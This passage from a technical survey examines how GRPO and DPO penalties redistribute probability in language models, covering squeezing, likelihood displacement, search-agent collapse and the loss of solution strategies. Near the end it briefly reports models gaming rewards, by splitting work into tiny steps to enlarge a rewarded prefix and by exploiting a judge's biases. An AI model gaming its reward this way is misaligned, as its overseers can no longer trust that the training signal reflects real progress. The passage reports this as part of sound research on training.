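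SALT, the paper's method for reducing cancellation, raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points and increased training time by about 8%. The gains were larger where cancellation was more severe. On the two versions of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, cancellation was mild (0.21 on the paper's scale) and accuracy rose by 1.1 and 1.3 points. On two sets of logic puzzles, cancellation was much stronger (0.52 and 0.55) and accuracy rose by 3.4 and 3.7 points.

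These gains depend partly on which responses SALT gives more weight, not only on its weaker penalties. When Chang and colleagues kept the same set of weights but no longer matched them to the responses' gradients, the results got worse.

Xie and colleagues go further and argue that the cancellation itself is harmful, because opposing signals on shared reasoning make the model ignore or unlearn valid patterns and swing back and forth. This can't be right within a single update. If the signals on a shared step add up to zero, they leave the step alone, and the model keeps what it already knew. Swings are more plausible when the signals fall in different updates, which could have happened in the experiment because it split each batch in two.

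One method dealt with the conflict by removing right and wrong responses that were too similar in quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 10 against a reference solution. Training ignored any right response that scored less than three points above the best wrong one, and any wrong response that scored less than three points below the worst right one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.1% to 45.9%, though accuracy on one of them, Minerva, fell from 40.0% to 36.7%.

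That result is weak evidence against cancellation. GPT-4o's scores add outside judgments of the reasoning, so the filter can also remove right answers that the model reached by luck. And because the filter removes responses after GRPO has set their weights, the remaining weights may no longer add up to zero. For example, if a group has four successes, which score 7, 10, 10 and 10, and four failures, which score 6, 5, 1 and 1, the filter drops one success and two failures. An opening that all eight shared then gets a net reward instead of a net weight of zero.

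Similarity between right and wrong responses can even help. If a right and a wrong response are identical up to the first error, the update falls entirely on the error and what follows, which is what critics of blanket penalties want. When the wrong response words the same sound reasoning differently, the penalty on that reasoning no longer fully cancels.

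## Where does the removed probability go?

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a penalty that makes one token less likely must make others more likely. When training penalizes the first words of a sound method, the harm depends on whether the model switches to another sound method or to a worse one.

### One penalty at a branch

A token's logit, z, is its score in the model's final layer. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

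p_i = e^(z_i) / sum over j of e^(z_j)

The log-probability of token k is therefore its logit minus the logarithm of that sum. Its derivative is 1 − p_k with respect to its own logit and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. A penalty moves the logits the opposite way. If s is the step size times the size of the advantage, then:

change in the penalized token's logit = −s × (1 − p_k)

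change in any other token's logit = +s × p_i

Likely alternatives gain more probability than rare ones because their logits rise by more, and because the same rise in a logit adds more probability to a token that is already fairly likely.

Suppose a model starts sound method A with probability 0.5, sound method B with probability 0.1 and a poor method with probability 0.4. The table shows the effect of a single penalty with s = 1.

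| | Sound method A | Sound method B | Poor method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After a penalty on A | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| After a penalty on B | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| After a penalty on the poor method | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The penalty on A changes the three logits by −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4. A's probability falls by 0.20, and 95% of that goes to the poor method because that method was already likely. Penalizing B sends most of the freed probability to A, the most likely option. Penalizing the poor method also raises A's probability, which is what a developer would want. Real training steps are much smaller, but the split is similar. A tiny penalty on A would give the poor method 91% of the freed probability.

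Zhu and colleagues describe this as redistribution guided by the model's prior, the probabilities it assigned before the update. Their simplified loss uses probability instead of log-probability, which multiplies every logit change by the penalized token's probability. The alternatives' logits still rise in the same proportions, but the penalty would lower B's probability to 0.09 instead of 0.03.

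### Penalties on unlikely tokens

A penalty can also lower the probability of tokens it doesn't target. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and training penalizes the third with s = 1. The new probabilities are about 0.96, 0.04 and 0.003. The second token loses about half its probability even though it wasn't penalized. Its logit rose by 0.08, but the first token's rose by 0.90, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

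For small penalties, an unpenalized token gains probability only if its probability plus the penalized token's exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. In this example that sum is 0.82, and the second and third tokens together have 0.10, so a small penalty on either one also lowers the other. At the branch above, the sum is 0.42, and a small penalty on any of the three methods would raise the probabilities of the other two.

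In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, penalizing an option always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other option. They named this the squeezing effect. It is generally stronger when the model strongly favors one option and when the penalized option was already unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland were trying to explain why both the preferred and the rejected response in a pair tend to become less likely over a long run of DPO. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many other kinds of response, including rephrasings and answers to unrelated questions. None of these other kinds became more likely during DPO.

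The missing probability went to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland took the most likely token at each position in the preferred response and found that the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. When they instead trained a model directly on the preferred responses, the log-probability of those responses rose only from −130 to −90. A string of most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good response, and they suggest that squeezing may explain why models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

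Their remedy also tests the explanation. Before DPO, they trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would then penalize text the model was more likely to produce. At first this made the model slightly worse, and it won 47% of comparisons with a model trained in the usual way, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. After six passes, those figures fell to 67% and 54%.

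*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same problem in models that process images and text, and traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. DPO shrinks its update on a pair once the model separates the two responses well, but often not by enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* reduces squeezing by changing how training updates the output layer, and reports better DPO results on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

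### When "No" turns into "Yes"

The softmax rule assumes that each logit can change independently. In a real model, all the logits at a position depend on the same hidden state, so probability can also move to a token that was not a leading alternative.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a minimal case in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They gave a model one statement, asked whether it agreed, and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-token answer to another. The preferred answer's probability fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point.

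Sometimes the change was harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes". Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call another kind catastrophic. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained probability.

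Squeezing can't explain these falls in the preferred answer's probability. With single-token answers, the reward and the penalty apply at the same position, and their effects on all the other logits cancel. If the logits could move independently, that probability would have to rise.

This happens because the model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the hidden state and a list of numbers that represents the token. DPO moves the hidden state toward the numbers for "No" minus those for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and what remains may fit "Yes" better than "No".

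For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that measures how similar the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses are. They sorted preference pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict these losses. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

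The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests by training them on pairs of their own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training rewarded one refusal and penalized the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop.

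### What changes with fresh samples

The softmax rule applies to any penalized token, whoever wrote it. But DPO often penalizes responses from a fixed dataset, while GRPO penalizes responses that the model has just written. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing is weaker when the model wrote the responses, because it already assigns them a higher probability.

Sampling also spreads the penalties in proportion to probability, so penalties on a question the model always fails cancel on average. At the branch, B's logit would rise by 0.1 in the 90% of cases where training penalized another method and fall by 0.9 in the other 10%, for an average change of zero. With a fixed dataset, training can penalize the same unlikely response on every pass, without penalties on other responses to offset the effect.

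Fresh samples also allow later updates to correct earlier mistakes. After the penalty on A, the poor method has a probability of 0.59, so the model will probably try it next. If that method fails and receives an equal penalty, the probabilities become 0.44 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.43 for the poor method, which is close to where they started. This correction works only if the poor method fails more often than the sound ones and the model still tries all of them.

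Displacement between similar responses carries over more fully. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues penalized the model's own responses, but sampled them before training and reused them. Displacement also occurred with fresh samples in the single-update GRPO experiments on mathematics. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

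### The collapse of search agents

The most serious damage seen in training with fresh samples has been in search agents, which often end up producing nonsense when trained under GRPO. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using a search engine. All four collapsed within 300 steps under ordinary GRPO.

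In the run described in most detail, the reward rose at first while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. Between steps 60 and 120, that likelihood declined slowly, even though the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to fall, until a final surge in the gradients ended the run.

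Deng and colleagues also measured the effect of single updates at several points in training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used the first 50 training questions and kept those with both correct and incorrect responses. Between steps 120 and 140, one GRPO update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of these questions.

One explanation for the collapse is a spiral in which penalties on failed responses lower the likelihood of similar correct ones, leaving the model less confident. Its token prediction errors then grow, so the next round of penalties affects other responses more strongly. Retrieved documents make this worse because they are unlike the text the model would write and lower its confidence in what comes next.

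By step 140, about 60% of failed responses began with a sound search, one that returned the same documents as a search in a correct response. The likelihood of the search in the failed response, including the reasoning before it, fell faster than that of the matching search in the correct response.

In one example, two responses to a question about the 2015 final of Australia's National Rugby League searched for the winner and retrieved the same documents. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and was right, while the other answered "North Queensland" and was wrong. GRPO penalized the second response's search as well as its incomplete answer.

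But the first response's search also earned a reward, which should have offset much of that penalty. The offset was incomplete because the two responses used different words. One began its reasoning with "I need hunting and insight", which also shows that the model's English was already deteriorating.

The order of events fits the proposed spiral but doesn't prove it. Entropy rose as the likelihood of correct responses fell, but the two measurements partly overlap, since a model that spreads its probability more widely gives a lower probability to almost everything it writes. Some other problem could also have caused both changes.

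An intervention by Deng and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They added a training term that resists any fall in the likelihood of responses with zero or positive advantages. It applies to one stretch of the model's writing at a time, and only if that stretch has become less likely as a whole. Without the term, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at around step 200. A weak version delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a version 20 times as strong prevented it through at least step 500. So preserving the likelihood of these responses can prevent the collapse, but the term resists every decline, whether or not penalties on sound searches caused it.

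### Sound steps or too many penalties?

Wu and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. In their runs, negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero across the responses to each question, so the excess probably arose because failed responses had more tokens.

Entropy rose in the first stage of the collapse, when the output became garbled, and fell in the second, when the model began to repeat itself. It fell because the model was concentrating its probability on a few tokens it already favored, not because the model was recovering. Wu and colleagues compare this second stage to squeezing.

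The softmax rule may explain how the first stage begins. A small penalty on the model's most likely token slightly raises the probability of every other token, including thousands that would make no sense there. Rewards lower those probabilities again, but a batch with too many penalties can leave them higher than before. This effect would average out only over unlimited fresh samples.

Wu and colleagues then made three successive changes to the training of Qwen2.5-7B and measured how many of its outputs were close to nonsense.

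| Change | Outputs close to nonsense |
|---|---|
| Opening tag moved into the input | 7.37% |
| Also weaker penalties on searches that look sound | 6.66% |
| Also rewards scaled up to match penalties on final answers | 0.00% |

Exempting sound searches from penalties barely reduced the nonsense, while balancing the rewards and penalties eliminated it. The balancing applied only to the last part of each response, where the model gives its answer. Wu and colleagues considered that part the main source of the excess.

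This order of changes does not show whether balancing would work by itself. Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B by removing the other two changes and varying only the balance. Equal rewards and penalties gave the best results, which suggests that balancing does work by itself. With weaker rewards, the model's language deteriorated and training eventually collapsed. With stronger rewards, training was stable, but the model explored less and stopped improving sooner.

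These experiments suggest that the collapse is caused mainly by an excess of penalties in general. Penalties on sound steps contribute to that excess, and their share could be larger than the table suggests because the test misses many sound searches. Exempting sound searches from penalties also improved the agent's answers, so those penalties can do harm without causing a collapse.

The remedy from Deng and colleagues also fits this explanation, since it counteracts penalties by maintaining the likelihood of good responses. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it prevented collapse in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but failed to produce a usable Qwen2.5-3B model, although Deng and colleagues had improved that same model with it. The two groups used different training questions and learning rates, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the added term restricted the model's exploration too much.

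### Leaving failed responses out

Masking, which excludes some text from the update, can also limit the damage. Search-agent training already masks retrieved documents because the model didn't write them. Some developers also mask whole responses that they expect to destabilize training.

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping limits how much this ratio can enlarge a reward but not a penalty, which can make failed responses especially destabilizing. If a penalized token has become ten times as likely since sampling, its penalty is ten times as large. Only a token that was unlikely at sampling can become that much more likely, so the largest penalties can fall on rare tokens, where squeezing is also strongest.

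SimpleTIR, a method for models that use tools, masks any response with a turn that contains neither a valid tool call nor a final answer. According to Deng and colleagues, its developers blamed instability on unlikely failed responses that receive excessively large weights. The mask removes the whole response, including any sound searches before the faulty turn.

In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, SimpleTIR only delayed the collapse, from step 58 to 65 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 40 to 54 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 292 to 310 for Qwen2.5-3B. A well-formed response with a wrong answer passes the filter and receives the full penalty, so most of the excess can remain. Masking by format therefore does little about the imbalance, although masking responses by how unlikely they had become might do more.

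### When the likely alternatives are good

Zhu and colleagues see the same redistribution as a strength. In their example, a model answers 6 to a problem whose correct answer is 7. Penalizing 6 raises the probability of 7 and the other candidates, in proportion to the probability each already had. If the model is strong in the subject, its next most likely answer is often correct.

Suppose a model chooses sound methods A and B with probabilities 50% and 10%, and a poor method with probability 40%. A and B each fail 40% of the time, and the poor method fails 90% of the time. Training penalizes every failure equally and never rewards a success. The average change in a method's logit is then s times its probability times the difference between the overall failure rate, 60%, and its own. With s = 1, the changes are +0.10 for A, +0.02 for B and −0.12 for the poor method. A single penalty on A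 moves probability mostly to the poor method, but over many attempts the average update moves probability from the poor method to the sound ones because they fail less often.

Now suppose the task is so hard that A and B fail 98% of the time and the poor method fails 99.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 98.6%, and the average push in A's favor is about 33 times weaker than before. But the model receives 64% more penalties, and each one moves probability around according to what was already likely. The useful signal can easily disappear in that noise. This fits the results of negative-only training, which helped with math the models could often do already but not with logic puzzles they almost never solved.

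Even with a good prior, more of the removed probability goes to familiar methods than to equally good but unfamiliar ones. In the easier example, A and B have the same failure rate, but A starts five times as likely as B. With small updates, about 97% of the probability that leaves the poor method goes to A and 3% to B.

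## Can good strategies lose to worse ones?

Suppose a model tries to solve a word problem by setting up an equation half the time and by guessing numbers and checking them the other half. Setting up the equation leads to the right answer 20% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake in the last step, solving for the unknown. Guessing works 40% of the time.

The overall success rate is 30%, so the start of the equation has an average weight of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the start of guessing has 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. Training therefore makes guessing more likely. Larger groups wouldn't help, because these are exact averages, not estimates from a sample. The update is also correct, because a model that always guessed would be right 40% of the time instead of 30%.

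Following the policy gradient can still lead to a poor result in the long run. Suppose the model gets everything before the last step of the equation right 90% of the time and the last step right 22% of the time. If it mastered the last step, the equation would succeed 90% of the time, more than twice as often as guessing. One part of the gradient reflects how accuracy would change if the model used the equation slightly more often with its present skills. Another reflects the change if the model got slightly better at the last step while using the equation as often as it does now. The big gain comes from using the equation more and getting better at the last step together, and the update doesn't account for that combination.

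Removing the penalties from sound steps might not be enough to favor the equation over guessing. If training exempts a correct setup, the setup's average weight becomes 0.2 × 0.7, or +0.14, slightly above guessing at +0.1. But guessing and checking is also a legitimate method, and its opening words contain no error. If the exemption covers them too, guessing averages 0.4 × 0.7, or +0.28, which is again higher than the equation. The exemption reliably favors the better strategy only if the other strategy contains an early error.

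### Learning to finish before giving up

When a response sets up the equation correctly but gets the last step wrong, training penalizes both parts. The penalty on the setup makes the model use the equation less often, and the penalty on the wrong last step makes other last steps more likely, including the right one. Successful responses reinforce the right step directly. So the equation's success rate rises while its share of the responses falls. If the success rate passes 40% while the model still uses the equation fairly often, that share starts to rise and the equation becomes the dominant strategy.

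The outcome depends on how common the equation is at the start and how quickly the model learns the last step. The table shows how far the equation's share falls before its success rate catches up with that of guessing, assuming average updates and a constant 40% success rate for guessing. In the first column of results, the last step is as easy to change as the choice of method. In the other two, the same training signal changes the last step a third or a tenth as much.

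| Equation's share at the start | Lowest share, last step learned at equal speed | At a third of the speed | At a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 88% | 79% |
| 50% | 42% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.03% |

A strategy that the model already favors is fairly safe, but a rare one whose last step is hard to learn nearly vanishes. With unlimited samples, equations would recover very slowly, even from a 0.03% share of responses, but real training uses small groups. When 0.7% of responses use an equation, only about 5% of groups of eight contain such a response, and the other groups give the model no practice at finishing an equation.

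If the last step is ordinary algebra, the model may learn it by practicing on other questions where it has no competing strategy. Other questions can't provide this practice if the last step occurs only with this strategy.

One experiment suggests that models change their choice of strategy more easily than their skill at carrying it out. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) compares models before and after PPO training on number puzzles, long sums and competition mathematics. The researchers sorted responses into solution patterns, then estimated each pattern's success rate by having the models continue from partial responses that used it. Training shifted the models toward patterns with high success rates, but the success rate of a given pattern often barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzles. If that holds more widely,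 the right-hand column of the table is the realistic one, but the finding is only that success rates "sometimes" stay the same.

Training can make even the best strategy less likely. Suppose the model uses its best strategy 5% of the time, with 90% success, and a familiar one 70% of the time, with 60% success. The remaining 25% of its attempts succeed 10% of the time. Both strategies beat the average success rate of 49%, but the model uses the familiar one 14 times as often, so the average update raises its score in the final layer almost four times as much. The best strategy's probability falls slightly even though its average weight is positive.

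Chen and colleagues call this stage "entanglement". They prove that the best strategy eventually wins in a simplified model with fixed success rates, but their bound on how long this takes can grow faster than exponentially as that strategy becomes rarer at the start. Here the reward for a common rival holds the best strategy back, so sparing the best strategy from penalties would only partly solve the problem.

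### A tree where the best path starts badly

Sullivan and Koller built a small task in which the opening of the best answer looks bad. They trained GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, to walk through a binary tree by writing "L" or "R" four times. One of the 16 possible paths, chosen at random, earned a reward of 1. Paths that began like the best one but left it earned a negative reward, and all the others earned 0.7.

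In one setting, the penalized paths earned −1 and shared only their first move with the best path. A model that chooses at random after that move earns −0.75 on average, while the opposite first move always earns 0.7. The shared first move earns more on average only if the model then finds the best path more than 85% of the time.

Each run lasted 250 steps, with 16 responses per group. The table shows how often the model took the best path in the last 50 steps, averaged over five random seeds.

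| Opening moves shared with the best path | Reward for leaving it | GRPO | Reweighted GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 40% | 57% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | −1.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0% | 38% |

GRPO ended at 0% where the reweighted version ended at 75%. The GRPO models had found the best path early in training, but they failed because they later stopped taking it.

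The reweighted version divides each token's weight by the number of responses that share the text up to and including that token. If eight of 16 responses begin with the same move, that move counts once instead of eight times. The opening is still penalized, but the penalty is smaller relative to the updates on later moves. This probably gives the model more time to learn the rest of the path before it stops choosing the opening. The learning rate also mattered, since neither method settled on the best path in any setting when Sullivan and Koller raised it fivefold.

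The same conflict appears in Sullivan and Koller's example of six responses, where the only response with a perfect score shares its opening with two that score zero. GRPO's update is equivalent to giving that opening a weight of −0.22 in each of the three responses, or −0.66 in total. But the part of the best response that no other response contains gets a weight of about +1.55, so their conclusion that the best response becomes less likely does not necessarily follow.

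Both examples use graded rewards, and in the tree a bad path scores worse than an ordinary failure. With rewards of 1 and 0, the same trap can arise if the alternative works 70% of the time, but Sullivan and Koller didn't test that version. Five runs per setting are too few to measure the size of the effect, as GRPO's uneven results of 40%, 0% and 20% suggest. A four-move tree also has no other questions on which the model could practice the later moves.

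The opening in the tree had a below-average reward for the models that stopped using it. GRPO correctly estimated that the other side led to higher reward at the time, but the models ended up with a lower reward than they could have reached.

### Can the model finish its abandoned openings?

This matters for language models only if their failed attempts contain openings that could lead to a correct answer. The continuation test by Liu and colleagues suggests that some do. Of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, 8 were solved by continuing from good prefixes but not by fresh attempts, and only one was solved by fresh attempts alone. But the test included far more tries from the prefixes than from scratch.

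An experiment with equal numbers of tries had a different result. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed 128 times in a row. They located the first error in a failed response to each problem and gave the model 32 more tries from each of four starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Success rate per try |
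|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The correct steps before the first error | 31 | 0.073% |
| Those steps and the original error | 29 | 0.071% |
| Those steps and a corrected next step | 80 | 1.56% |

Starting from the good prefixes worked slightly worse than starting fresh. Fresh attempts also solved 40 problems that the model had failed 128 times, so more fresh attempts would probably have solved some of the eight AIME questions too.

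The corrected step raised the success rate about 20-fold. The openings therefore resemble the equation with the wrong last step, since they help the model little now but would help much more once it can continue correctly. A penalty that makes these openings less likely has almost no effect on present success, but it could greatly reduce later success if the model was about to learn the missing step.

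The same model wrote the corrections, but with access to a reference solution. Corrections it wrote without the solution solved only 47 problems. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but a correction could still include much of the solution's main idea. They also didn't test the same hint without the opening, so the opening's contribution is unknown.

In the same work, Yang and colleagues found that a correction is more useful when the model keeps the opening. They fine-tuned the model on the corrected steps, either with or without the correct steps that preceded them. The model solved 202 of 235 problems when it learned both, compared with 162 when it learned only the corrections. They had expected the difference because a model that starts differently may never reach the point where the correction applies.

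### Strategies that disappear during training

Several studies have tracked the strategies models use during reinforcement learning and found that models settle on fewer of them. None isolates penalties on sound but unfinished approaches as the cause. To do so, a study would have to track how often models use each approach and how often it succeeds, then remove only those penalties and see whether the approaches that otherwise disappear survive and improve.

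*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest large-scale example. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose better ways to train a small language model. A separate system wrote and ran the code for each idea. Each idea's reward rose with the small model's performance and was zero if the code failed.

At the start, 51 of 128 proposals were variants of two simple ideas: swapping one type of normalization layer for another, and averaging successive saved versions of the model. After 68 rounds, the count had risen to 119 of 128. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, while the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend.

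Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, and the model's reasoning became much shorter during training. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning produced more complex ideas, which the separate system that wrote the code couldn't implement as reliably. If so, the model abandoned some ambitious ideas because of failures in the last step. But training couldn't improve that step, because only the proposing model was trained, and it could only learn to suggest ideas that were easier to implement. Si and colleagues also mention other possible causes, including too little variety in the original model.

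In mathematics, results can improve while the range of approaches narrows. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach, then counted the different approaches in sets of 16 correct solutions. In a check beforehand, GPT-5.2 agreed with human judgments on 85% of 80 pairs.

| Model | Approaches per 16 correct solutions | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
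|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before GRPO | 2.30 | 15.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after GRPO | 1.79 | 27.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before GRPO | 1.96 | 19.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 1.76 | 37.1 | 71.7 |

The models used fewer approaches but solved more questions, even with 32 attempts. This makes a serious loss of good strategies unlikely, at least over this length of training. However, the count of approaches includes only correct solutions, so it misses any approach that the model never carries out correctly. Those are the approaches most threatened by penalties on every step of a failed response.

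A model's solutions can also become less varied without any penalty on sound work. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used tasks with many right answers, such as coloring a graph, and had a program identify which solution the model had found. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128.

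All correct solutions earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor any of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss of some solutions to a feedback loop in which a small early lead keeps growing, which can also narrow positive-only training. As a solution becomes rare, its expected effect on the update approaches zero, so the loss is hard to reverse. The same loop could eliminate a good strategy that was never unfairly penalized.

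*All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the variety of reasoning in two Qwen vision-language models dropped sharply in the first 20 steps of GRPO training. This timing fits the idea that training settles on a strategy before the alternatives have been trained much. An approach that needed a few hundred steps to become effective would have had little chance of surviving. But the drop in variety doesn't show that the lost approaches would have improved.

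GRPO can leave a valid strategy rare if the model seldom used it before training. *SAGE* (2026) searched correct solutions for keywords and found that proof by contradiction was extremely rare both before and after GRPO. It became much more common when training made the model explore alternative branches. These results provide no evidence that penalties reduced its use.

### The cost of keeping a strategy alive

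Defenders of outcome reward can reply that an approach the model can't finish should become less likely. In the opening example, a model that keeps using the equation half the time loses 10 points of accuracy until it learns the last step. It may never learn that step, and outcome reward alone gives no way to tell a strategy the model can learn to finish from one it can't.

This preference for present success is built into the objective. For fixed success rates, Chen and colleagues show that the optimal model multiplies each strategy's original probability by e^(success rate/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the formula has no term for future improvement. With β at 0.1, a success rate 20 percentage points higher for guessing would multiply the odds in its favor by about 7. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as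 a typical value for β, which makes the preference nearly absolute.

The same rule applies to traits that the reward ignores. In a simplified GRPO simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits became more common when they occurred with high reward and less common when they occurred with low reward. Setting up an equation that the model can't solve occurs with low reward, so it should become less common.

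Preserving more strategies can lower accuracy on a single attempt. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base trained to maximize pass@k solved 54.6% of AIME questions within 128 attempts, compared with 49.9% when trained with GRPO. With one attempt, its accuracy was 12.2%, compared with 15.4% for GRPO. Which method is better depends on how many attempts the user can run and whether there is a way to identify the correct one.

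Models can also exploit direct rewards for promising work. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole good prefix of failed responses, the model began to divide its work into many tiny steps, which put more text into the rewarded part. Lee and colleagues tried rewarding approaches that a language model judged to be different, and their model learned to exploit the judge's biases without broadening its approaches. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas but stopped early because they saw no clear gains.

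Replaying past successes is a more promising way to protect strategies. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one correct example of each solution the model found and kept training it on all of them equally. This improved the variety of solutions and the share of problems solved within eight attempts, in models of three sizes. Some of the improvement may come from extra training on correct answers.

Replay could keep the equation in use, because the equation already succeeds 20% of the time. Replay doesn't help an approach that has never reached a right answer, even if its opening steps are sound.

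## Does sparing sound steps produce better models?

Models usually score somewhat higher when training weakens the penalty on steps that seem sound. The gains over GRPO are mostly one to three points in mathematics and larger in search. Their cause is less clear, because the methods also change other things, such as the total penalty on failed responses or the amount of outside help.

### Weaker penalties on selected tokens

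Deng and colleagues choose which tokens to spare by using their formula to score how much penalizing each token holds back successful responses. They don't judge whether any step is correct.

The method also uses the successful responses to set the cutoff. It scores their tokens in the same way, averages the scores within each response, and takes the lowest average. A token in a failed response gets a weaker penalty if it scores above the cutoff.

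In the single-update tests, Deng and colleagues removed the penalty on these tokens completely, but in full training runs they multiplied it by 2 × |0.5 − p|, where p is the share of the group that got the question right. With four right answers out of eight, the penalty disappears. With two or six it falls by half, and with one or seven it falls by a quarter. GRPO gives its heaviest penalty to the lone failure on an easy question, so the sound steps in that response still receive most of the penalty.

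The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training set | GRPO | With weaker penalties on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The method scored higher in all five comparisons, but the margins depend on very few questions. Each model answered each question once. One correct answer adds 0.67 points to the average if it is on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 0.5 points if it is on AMC, which has 40. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, one more correct answer on AIME accounts for most of the 0.8-point gain. For Qwen2.5-3B, five more correct answers on AMC add 2.5 points, slightly more than the whole gain.

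To test whether the choice of tokens matters, Deng and colleagues also weakened the penalty on every token of the failed responses. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 40.00, below ordinary GRPO. This result favors selective weakening, but the model solved three fewer AMC questions, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

The results for different multipliers also suggest how noisy the scores are. Multiplying by 1 − p gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B its best average, 42.66, and Qwen2.5-3B its worst, 34.68. Multiplying by p reversed the order, giving 40.60 for the first model and 36.54 for the second. This could be due to a real difference between the models or to chance.

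### Credit for the good prefix

Liu and colleagues use a process reward model only to find the first error. They then give credit to the opening of a failed response and penalize what follows. Before subtracting a baseline, each token has one of three values:

- 1 in a successful response;
- α in the protected opening of a failed response;
- 0 in the rest of a failed response.

The baseline is found by averaging these values within each response, then averaging the results over the group. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5 and leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The protected opening is slightly shorter than the good prefix, to prevent a kind of cheating described below. If the process reward model finds no error in a failed response, no part of it gets credit.

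The table shows the resulting weights for a group of eight responses, assuming all are equally long and the protected opening is a third of each failed response.

| Right answers out of 8 | Right response | Protected opening | Rest of failed response | Whole failed response under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | +0.33 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
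| 7 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 | −0.88 |

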